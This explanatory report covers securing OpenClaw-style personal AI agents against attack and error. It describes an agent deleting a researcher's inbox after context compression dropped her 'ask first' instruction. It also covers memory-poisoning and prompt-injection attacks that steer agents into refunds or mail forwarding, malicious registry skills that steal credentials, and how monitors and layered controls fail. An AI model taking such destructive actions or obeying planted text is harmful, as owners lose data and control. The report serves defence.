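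The study probably overstates the danger from a stranger's email. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, the channel an owner would use, and the agents rarely refused to update their memory. The study doesn't show how often text hidden in an email could plant the same memory. It also covers only one agent program and hand-written attacks, and newer models may do better. But the researchers didn't combine different kinds of poisoning, which might have made the attacks stronger.

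They then tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5. One added warnings to its memory, such as a note that refunds are irreversible. Another added general rules of caution to its standing instructions. A third was a security skill called GuardianClaw, a checklist that made the agent ask, before an important action, whether the owner had clearly ordered it and whether anyone could undo it. The percentages again show successful attacks:

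| Defence | No poisoning | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 | 89.2 | 85.4 | 88.5 |
| Warnings in memory | 8.3 | 35.8 | 36.2 | 76.9 |
| Rules of caution | 13.3 | 55.0 | 49.2 | 75.4 |
| GuardianClaw, loaded at the start | 1.7 | 17.5 | 9.2 | 63.8 |
| GuardianClaw, installed only | 16.7 | 71.7 | 76.2 | 83.1 |

The checklist worked well against false memories and false contacts, but only if the researchers loaded it at the start of each session. When they only installed it, the agent didn't open it. Even when loaded, it did little against harmful scripts, which run outside the model's reasoning.

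A fourth measure was an instruction to the agent to show its owner any lasting change to its memory or instructions and wait for approval. This cut the share of malicious changes accepted from 87.0% to 5.0%, averaged over the four models. But the share of legitimate changes accepted also fell, from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Wang and colleagues conclude that the protection effectively stops the agent from learning. That may be too pessimistic, because the test apparently counted changes as blocked while they were still awaiting approval, and an owner could have approved the legitimate ones. The study didn't measure how well owners would tell legitimate changes from malicious ones, and frequent requests would add to approval fatigue.

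A limit outside the model is a better defence, because a false memory can't change it. If Ana's task doesn't include refunds, a checkpoint would refuse them whatever the agent remembers. The protection is weaker if a model drafts the task's limits from Ana's request, since a model that has read the false memory might include refunds in "the usual" work. Silverlock proposes starting a task in a restricted state when its inputs include unclassified notes from memory, which would address this, but he gives no test results. For skills, Wang and colleagues recommend signed code, sandboxed scripts and human approval before a script runs, but they did not test these either.

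### Malicious skills on ClawHub

If Ana installs an attacker's skill herself, the attacker doesn't need access to her agent. In early February 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instruction file and an account more than a week old, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

The security company Koi had by then checked all 2,857 skills on the registry. An OpenClaw agent helped with the search, and a researcher, Oren Yomtov, validated each finding. Koi's *clawhavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports 341 malicious skills, 335 of which appeared to belong to one campaign that Koi named ClawHavoc. Those 335 posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools or Gmail and calendar connections, and told users to install a supposed prerequisite that stole passwords and keys. Of the other six, two hid a back door in otherwise working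 code, and one that posed as a weather tool sent a file of OpenClaw's secrets to an outside website.

Other organisations also counted malicious skills. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* cites Antiy CERT, a security response team that traced malicious skills to 12 publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites an estimate by Bitdefender, another security vendor. *SKILLLITE* (2026) describes a study of several public registries that counted only skills the researchers had confirmed as malicious. Koc and colleagues, from the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review.

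| Date in 2026 | Source | Skills examined | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of February | Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) |
| Early February | Bitdefender, in Unit 42 | A sample from OpenClaw's first weeks | About 17% |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT, in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* | Total not given | At least 1,184 |
| 16 February | Koi | More than 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 (under 8%) |
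| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) |
| Month not given | Study in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 from public registries | 157 (0.2%) |

The registry grew quickly, so the malicious share fell between Koi's two counts even though the number of malicious skills more than doubled. Koi had also given ClawHub its list for removal, so a later snapshot should contain fewer of these skills. Some differences remain hard to explain. Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one for what seems to be the same campaign. *SKILLLITE* quotes Cisco's figure of more than 800 malicious skills, roughly 20% of the registry. That implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, far fewer than Koi counted in mid-February. *SoK* (2026) gives a malicious share of 36.8%, which doesn't fit any of the other counts.

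Counts of malicious skills also depend on the definition. ClawHub's review in May labelled 206 skills malicious and another 25,504 suspicious, often because they asked for broad powers. A skill can also be unsafe without being malicious. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba et al., 2026) cites a Cisco report that 26% of about 31,000 skills contained at least one vulnerability. Koi, Cisco and Bitdefender sell security products, while the OpenClaw Foundation has an interest in a trustworthy registry. The audits consistently show that attackers published hundreds of malicious skills in early 2026, but they don't establish what share of today's skills is malicious.

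OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, scan published skills and rescan them daily. By May, ClawHub was using three kinds of scanner, and Koc and colleagues found that they seldom agreed. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, while SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, flagged only 14, because it mainly looks for risky instructions and excessive powers, not known malware. The final verdicts came mostly from a language model, and the published data includes no human judgements to check them against.

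Scanning is therefore in use, but this data doesn't show how many malicious skills it misses. ClawHub's developers have proposed adding digital signatures. A signature could show Ana that nobody had altered a skill since its publisher signed it, but not that the publisher was honest. If she knows enough about programming, she can avoid the registry by writing her own skills, or read a skill's scripts before she installs it.

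### Permitted but unwanted actions

Ying and colleagues describe a case from February 2026 in which an agent deleted a Meta researcher's inbox. She had told the agent to ask first, but context compression removed that instruction. The agent had permission to delete mail, so neither the harness nor the mail service blocked it.

An unauthorised action breaks a rule that someone has set. The deletion of the researcher's mail was authorised but unwanted. A checkpoint can block every action the agent isn't permitted to take, but it can't block a permitted action that the owner doesn't want, and no owner can list everything they want in advance. For example, Ana might want her agent to delete old newsletters but keep the one in which a friend published a poem.

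An instruction to ask first can become a real limit if the harness enforces it. The harness would hold each deletion until the owner answered, even if the model had forgotten the instruction. Other limits would have reduced the damage without any questions:

| Limit | Effect in the Meta case | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to delete | The service would have refused every deletion | The agent can only suggest what to delete |
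| A cap of 20 deletions a day | She would have lost at most 20 messages | A large clean-up takes days or needs approval |
| Deletion only to the trash | She could have restored the messages | She has to notice before the service empties the trash |

These effects are inferred from how the limits work, not from an experiment. The cap has to count messages rather than requests, because one Gmail API request can change the labels of up to 1,000 messages. Caps also help with other errors. One Reddit user in Akhond and colleagues' study reported that an agent kept repeating a failed task overnight and used about two million tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) in six hours. A spending limit would have stopped it sooner.

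Reversibility helps in fewer cases, because some actions can't be undone. Ana can recover a letter from the trash, but she can't recall one that her agent has sent. For actions like sending, she needs to require approval beforehand or set a low limit on what the agent can do.

The GuardianClaw checklist is the reply with the most test data. Wang, Tu and colleagues report that it reduced harmful actions by an unpoisoned agent from 26.7% to 1.7%, though they tested it on only one model. But the checklist is text in the model's context, like the Meta researcher's instruction, so automatic compression could remove it in the same way.

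### Scopes wider than the task

Limits such as "no deletion" are most reliable when the service enforces them. Gmail's API can enforce some of these limits. Its `gmail.modify` scope lets a program move mail to the trash but not delete it permanently. If the agent in Wang, Tu and colleagues' test had been given only this scope, Gmail would have blocked the permanent deletions.

For many other tasks, the narrowest suitable scope still permits much more than Ana wants:

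| Task | Narrowest suitable scope | What else it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Read Marta's latest letter | `gmail.readonly` | Reading every message and attachment |
| Save a draft for Ana to check | `gmail.compose` | Sending mail to anyone |
| Send Marta the new time of a call | `gmail.send` | Sending any text to anyone |
| Archive old newsletters | `gmail.modify` | Reading all mail, sending mail and moving any message to the trash |
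| Permanently delete one message | Full access | Permanently deleting the entire mailbox |

Gmail has no scope for writing drafts without sending them, so an owner who wants to check every email before it goes out can't rely on the token alone to enforce that. The scopes also don't let her restrict an agent to one correspondent, one label, the past week or a certain number of messages. A narrower scope, `gmail.metadata`, shows senders and subject lines but not message text, which is enough for sorting mail but not for answering it.

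The best reply is to give the broad token to a credential broker and have the broker apply a narrower rule. Gmail's API uses different endpoints for saving a draft and sending one, so a broker can let the agent save drafts but not send them. Restricting the agent to Marta's letters is harder because a request for a message contains only an identifier. The broker would have to fetch the message and check the sender before deciding whether to pass it on.

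Brokers with rules like these are still at an early stage. Cloudflare's WriteGuard has no published results, and the Corvic experiment did not test limits on actions. The rules protect Ana only if her agent has no other way into the mailbox, such as a browser where she is logged in.

Google could offer narrower permissions itself. Add-ons that run inside Gmail can already get temporary access to just the message the user has open, but an outside program such as Ana's agent can't request this.

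## The two models compared and combined

The table below applies both models to the same seven events. The network-centric column covers listening addresses, firewalls, egress allowlists and the limits services set on where requests may come from. The agent-centric column covers task limits, checks on each action, delegated tokens and credential brokers, all of which depend on who is acting and for what purpose.

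| Event | Network-centric model | Agent-centric model |
|---|---|---|
| A web page reaches the local gateway | Doesn't stop it, because the owner's browser connects from the same machine | Stops it if the gateway checks which website is calling and has a password too long to guess |
| Malware reads a token file | Can block the upload if the malware runs inside the sandbox and uses an unlisted host | Leaves no token to read if a broker holds it somewhere the malware can't reach |
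| An injected mail asks the agent to forward messages | Doesn't stop it, because the agent needs the mail service | Stops it if the task excludes that recipient and the agent has no other way into the mailbox |
| A thief uses a stolen token elsewhere | Stops it if the service accepts the token only from approved addresses | Stops it if the token needs a private key that the thief didn't get |
| A malicious skill runs | Limits where its script can send data if the sandbox confines every child process | Stops harmful tool calls, but stops the script only if it can't act outside the harness |
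| The agent errs within its permissions | Doesn't stop it, unless the error involves an unlisted host | Reduces the damage if the owner set a cap, an undo or an approval for that kind of action |
| A shared agent reveals one person's data to another | Doesn't stop it, because both people use the same channel | Stops it if the harness keeps each person's data in a separate context |

Network rules can prevent harm that requires a connection the owner could rule out in advance, such as a script's upload to an unknown server. They don't depend on detecting the attack, so they also work on programs that nobody expected to run. They fail when a harmful request uses a connection that has to be allowed for useful ones.

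Agent-centric controls work when the harm requires an action outside the task. Several of them also work only if every action passes through the check. A rule about tasks can't guarantee this, because it depends on which programs can open which connections.

Both models do worst in the last two rows, where each individual request may be allowed. In a workplace example from Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026), one of Meta's in-house agents posted advice in an internal forum without an employee's approval. For shared agents, Silverlock suggests labelling every item in the agent's context with the authority used to obtain it. The system would check the labels against the rights of the person asking, before the data enters the context and again before an answer leaves. The language model can't be trusted to preserve the labels as it writes, and Silverlock knows of no widely deployed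 system that covers the whole path from incoming data to outgoing answer.

### Why each model needs the other

An agent can bypass a harness rule against sending mail if it can run a script that reads Ana's mail token from the disk and contacts the mail service directly. OpenAI's guide for companies makes the same point about pairing a command tool with unrestricted network access, and recommends testing tools together as well as individually.

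Ana can close this gap by keeping the token with a credential broker on another machine and adding a network rule that lets the agent's sandbox contact only that broker. The broker connects to the mail service, so the sandbox no longer needs that service on its allowlist. The allowlist shrinks from several companies' servers, each with many customers, to one program that she controls.

The broker still needs a definition of what the agent may do, because even a decrypted request doesn't show whether Ana wanted to write to that recipient. A rule tied to the task can provide one, and the network rule prevents the agent from bypassing it.

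A popular rule of thumb covers only part of the problem. According to Computer Weekly's *Why OpenClaw agents are the next big enterprise challenge* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, advises companies to let an agent do any two of three things: access sensitive information, run code and communicate with the outside world. Willison's lethal trifecta differs in one item, listing exposure to untrusted content instead of running code. A mail agent that can't run code follows Huang's rule, but a planted letter could still make it forward Ana's correspondence.

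Some limits work best when the service itself enforces them. OpenAI's guide advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits. For example, Ana's code host can require a person to approve every merge. An agent with an ordinary contributor's token can't get around that rule even if the harness, the broker and the sandbox all fail. But if Ana gives the agent an administrator's token, it may be able to switch the rule off.

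### When two layers fail together

Adding a second layer helps most when the two layers fail for different reasons. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a network layer and an agent-centric layer each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past both is:

0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01, or 1%

Now suppose a shared fault disables both layers in 3% of cases, and that they work as before in the other 97%. The share becomes:

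0.03 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.0397, or about 4%

Most of the attacks that succeed now do so because of the shared fault. Improving each layer separately then achieves less than one might expect:

| Illustrative assumption | Attacks that get past both layers |
|---|---|
| Each layer misses 10%, with no shared fault | 1.0% |
| Each layer misses 10%, with a shared fault in 3% of cases | 4.0% |
| Each layer misses 5%, with a shared fault in 3% of cases | 3.2% |
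| Each layer misses 10%, with a shared fault in 1.5% of cases | 2.5% |

Halving the shared fault helps more here than making both layers twice as good. These averages also assume a fixed mix of attacks, but a real attacker can choose the kind that a layer handles worst. An allowlist that includes the mail service misses every attempt to forward letters through it. The network layer contributes nothing against that attack, so the combined miss rate is the agent-centric layer's 10%.

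Ana could create a shared fault, for example, by running the harness and the proxy under her own account on one laptop, where the same malware could change both. She might also approve an unfamiliar host and the message going there with two quick clicks. A reviewing model can share a weakness with the agent it reviews. In OpenAI's internal Codex set-up, the reviewing model receives the planned action and recent context, so planted text in that context could reach both models. The sandbox is a more independent second layer because it enforces its limits without interpreting the text.

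In Silverlock's design, the harness and the network both depend on the same task policy and the same record of what the agent has read. He therefore requires these shared parts to fail closed, meaning that the agent loses access if they break down. This protects against an outage, though it interrupts the agent's work. It doesn't protect against a mistake in the policy, because both layers would enforce the same mistake.

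### Three set-ups for Ana

OpenAI's guide offers three measures for comparing agent set-ups:

- Reachable surface: which data and systems are open to the agent, what it can do with them, and where it can connect.
- Effective blast radius: the harm that is still possible after the controls have been applied.
- Maximum completed effect: the most serious outcome the agent can produce before something requires another independent decision.

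A control can improve one measure and leave another unchanged. The guide describes an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies for a person to approve. Approval limits what the agent can send, but the agent has already read the cases and could disclose them through any other route it is allowed to use.

Ana could run her agent in one of these ways:

- On her laptop, under her own account, with all her tokens, an open internet connection and OpenClaw's default of running commands without asking.
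- On a separate machine with none of her files, an egress allowlist and the same full tokens.
- On a separate machine that can contact only a broker. The broker lets the agent read mail, save drafts, move existing calendar events without adding guests, and propose changes in one private repository. It also passes requests to the model provider, using Ana's own key.

The entries below follow from these permissions, not from a test, and assume that the controls work.

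| Measure | Laptop, full access | Isolated machine, full tokens | Isolated machine, broker and narrow access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | Her files, browser logins, home network and connected accounts, and any internet host | Files she puts on the machine, her connected accounts and the listed hosts | Files she puts on the machine and the operations the broker permits |
| Effective blast radius | Theft or loss of almost anything on the laptop or in the accounts | Theft or loss of data in the accounts, and theft of the tokens | Exposure of her mail to people who can read the repository, and a disrupted calendar |
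| Maximum completed effect | Erasing her files, or sending her mail and passwords to a stranger | Sending her whole mailbox to a stranger, or overwriting her colleagues' code | Publishing a private letter to her colleagues, or moving all her appointments |

*Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026) calls such agents insecure by default because a single loop combines untrusted input, autonomous action, extensions and privileged access to the system. The laptop set-up keeps all four together. According to a sponsored article in Cybersecurity Dive, the malware behind one skill searches a Mac for data including browser sessions, saved passwords, SSH keys and cloud credentials. On a separate machine, the malware would find only what Ana had put there.

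Moving the agent to another machine does not change what her tokens allow, so a planted letter that makes the agent forward her mail works equally well on either machine. 1Password, which sells a password manager, describes a customer who first installed OpenClaw on a main laptop, then gave the agent its own Mac mini, email address and password-manager account, as if it were a new employee. The separate accounts protect the customer's own mail and passwords, which the separate computer alone can't do.

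The broker and the narrow permissions limit what a manipulated agent can do, but Ana has to send her own drafts, and someone has to write and maintain the broker's rules. Even a small omission in those rules could expose her data. For example, if the broker let the agent add guests to calendar events, a manipulated agent could invite a stranger and include text from her mail in the invitation.

Parts of this set-up already exist. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, updated in April 2026, separates the harness from the environment where model-written code runs, which keeps credentials out of that environment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI updates Agents SDK, adds sandbox for safer code execution* (2026). Thoughtworks points to Gondolin, a tool that runs small virtual machines in which programs see only placeholders for API keys. Gondolin substitutes the real keys as requests leave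 the virtual machine. These tools keep secrets away from the agent's code, but Ana would still need a rule that distinguishes saving a draft from sending it.

Jamieson O'Reilly, who found exposed gateways in January, later became OpenClaw's security adviser. He told Infosecurity Magazine, in *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, that there was "no perfectly secure set-up". Even the broker set-up is not perfectly secure, because it lets the agent read private mail and write where other people can see it.

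### Deployments that combine the models

OpenAI combines both kinds of control for Codex, its coding agent. In the internal set-up it described in May 2026, a sandbox limits where Codex can write, and a network policy limits which hosts it can contact. Rules for individual commands let Codex do some things without asking, such as view proposed code changes, and can block dangerous commands or require approval for them. Login tokens stay in the operating system's protected store, and staff can't override the requirements administrators set.

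The logs also combine the two models. A security program on the computer can record that Codex started a process or attempted a connection, but not why. Codex's logs record the user's request, the tool calls, the approvals and the network proxy's decisions. Another AI agent compares these records and sends its analysis to the security team. OpenAI gives no figures on how many attacks or mistakes this arrangement has caught.

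One of the sample settings allows Codex to contact programs on the same computer, which developers often need to test their work. If the computer also runs an OpenClaw gateway, the setting could let Codex contact the gateway too. The setting may be safe for each product alone, so an owner would notice the problem only by considering the two together.

OpenAI also runs agents that, like OpenClaw, stay active between tasks. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists five elements of the company's approach: trusted control-plane services (the programs that manage the agents), Codex's sandboxing, automatic review, agent identity, and observability (recording enough to see what the agents do). Sandboxing restricts where an agent's programs can act, while identity and review apply to the agent and its actions.

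OpenClaw Enterprise grew out of work at OpenAI, which donated it to the OpenClaw Foundation. Red Hat and NVIDIA now help develop it. Lin says it combines sandboxing, reviews by language models and fine-grained permissions with hard boundaries between trusted and untrusted workloads. Organisations can run it on their own servers and replace the harness, the model or the sandbox with another product.

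Red Hat and OpenAI were running internal pilots at the time of Lin's announcement on 29 September 2026. Version 1.0 was planned for later in the year, and a reference architecture showing how the protections work together was due within weeks. The announcement includes no test results, so it shows that the combination is in use but not how well it resists attack.

Lin also writes that OpenAI runs OpenClaw agents with full access to codebases. He quotes an employee who praises an internal agent, Androidclaw, for finding a fault, proposing a fix and merging it. OpenAI's guide gives a stricter example of a coding agent that may propose a fix but not merge it. The employee doesn't say what checks come before a merge. If no person or independent rule has to approve the merge, Androidclaw's maximum completed effect includes changing the company's shared code.

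Organisations other than technology companies are also starting to combine controls. United Nations University has built an OpenClaw platform for organisations. It runs in hardened containers, with single sign-on, audit trails and network isolation. Each user gets a workspace, but this keeps users' data separate only if the agents' memory and credentials are separate too.

Silverlock recommends that a company just starting out choose one agent with a limited job and make two changes. The first is to replace the agent's standing key with a short-lived credential for the task. The second is to force tool calls through the harness and all outside connections through a network checkpoint. A private owner can copy much of the network setup, but usually depends on each online service to provide the short-lived credential.

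### What one person can do today

The following order is a judgement about how much harm each step prevents for the effort it takes. No study has ranked these steps, and an owner with unusual accounts or habits might choose a different order.

1. Disconnect the accounts that could do the most damage. This takes minutes and works whatever goes wrong with the agent. Thoughtworks' main advice in February 2026 was to keep such agents away from sensitive data and high-stakes operations. Ana should start with her bank, her password manager and the mailbox that receives password resets. If the agent has to handle mail, she can give it a mailbox of its own and forward only the letters it needs. A planted letter could still mislead it, but there would be much less to steal.

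2. Update the agent and close its gateway. Ana should install the current version, keep the gateway on the loopback address and protect it with a long random token. OpenClaw's documentation says the gateway refuses to listen beyond the local machine unless authentication is working. If she needs remote access, a VPN or an SSH tunnel is safer than an open port. A tunnel can make the gateway available to her laptop's browser, so the token still matters.

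3. Remove skills from strangers. This costs nothing if Ana doesn't use them. If she needs one, she should read its scripts and keep to the version she has read. She shouldn't rely on the registry's warnings alone. In a single month, OpenClaw's team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub, of which about 460 were appeals from authors whose skills the automatic check had wrongly flagged as suspicious. Frequent false alarms make it easier to ignore a real one.

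4. Replace broad tokens with narrow ones. Ana can create a code-host token for one repository and give the agent read-only access wherever that is enough. She then has to revoke the old tokens, since copies may survive in transcripts and configuration files. This might take an hour, and the new limits apply even if someone takes over the agent completely.

5. Move the agent to a separate machine. An old computer or a virtual machine will do, provided Ana doesn't copy her files and browser logins onto it. Thoughtworks treats a separate user account on the same computer as the minimum, and advises assuming that an attacker will eventually take over whatever machine the agent runs on. For someone who lets the agent run commands on a laptop full of private files, this step should come much earlier.

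6. Limit the actions that can't be undone, and practise stopping the agent. The harness should ask before the agent pays, deletes in bulk or writes to someone new. Ana also needs a way to stop it when she is away from home. Summer Yue, the Meta researcher whose agent deleted her mail, wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer, according to TechTarget's *The OpenClaw security risks every CISO needs to know*. Ana should test the stop command and keep a list of the pages where she can revoke each token.

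7. Add an egress allowlist and a credential broker. Thoughtworks calls limits on outbound traffic the most underrated control for agents, and they would come higher in a ranking by protection alone. They come last here because they take the most work to set up and maintain, and because the services Ana needs can still carry her data out. Secret storage is becoming easier. 1Password says its new connection to Codex supplies credentials through a file held in memory, so that nothing is stored on the disk, as IT Brew's *New partnership between 1Password and OpenAI provides access tools, privacy* reports. That protects against malware that searches the disk later, but a program that can read the file while it is open could still copy the credentials.
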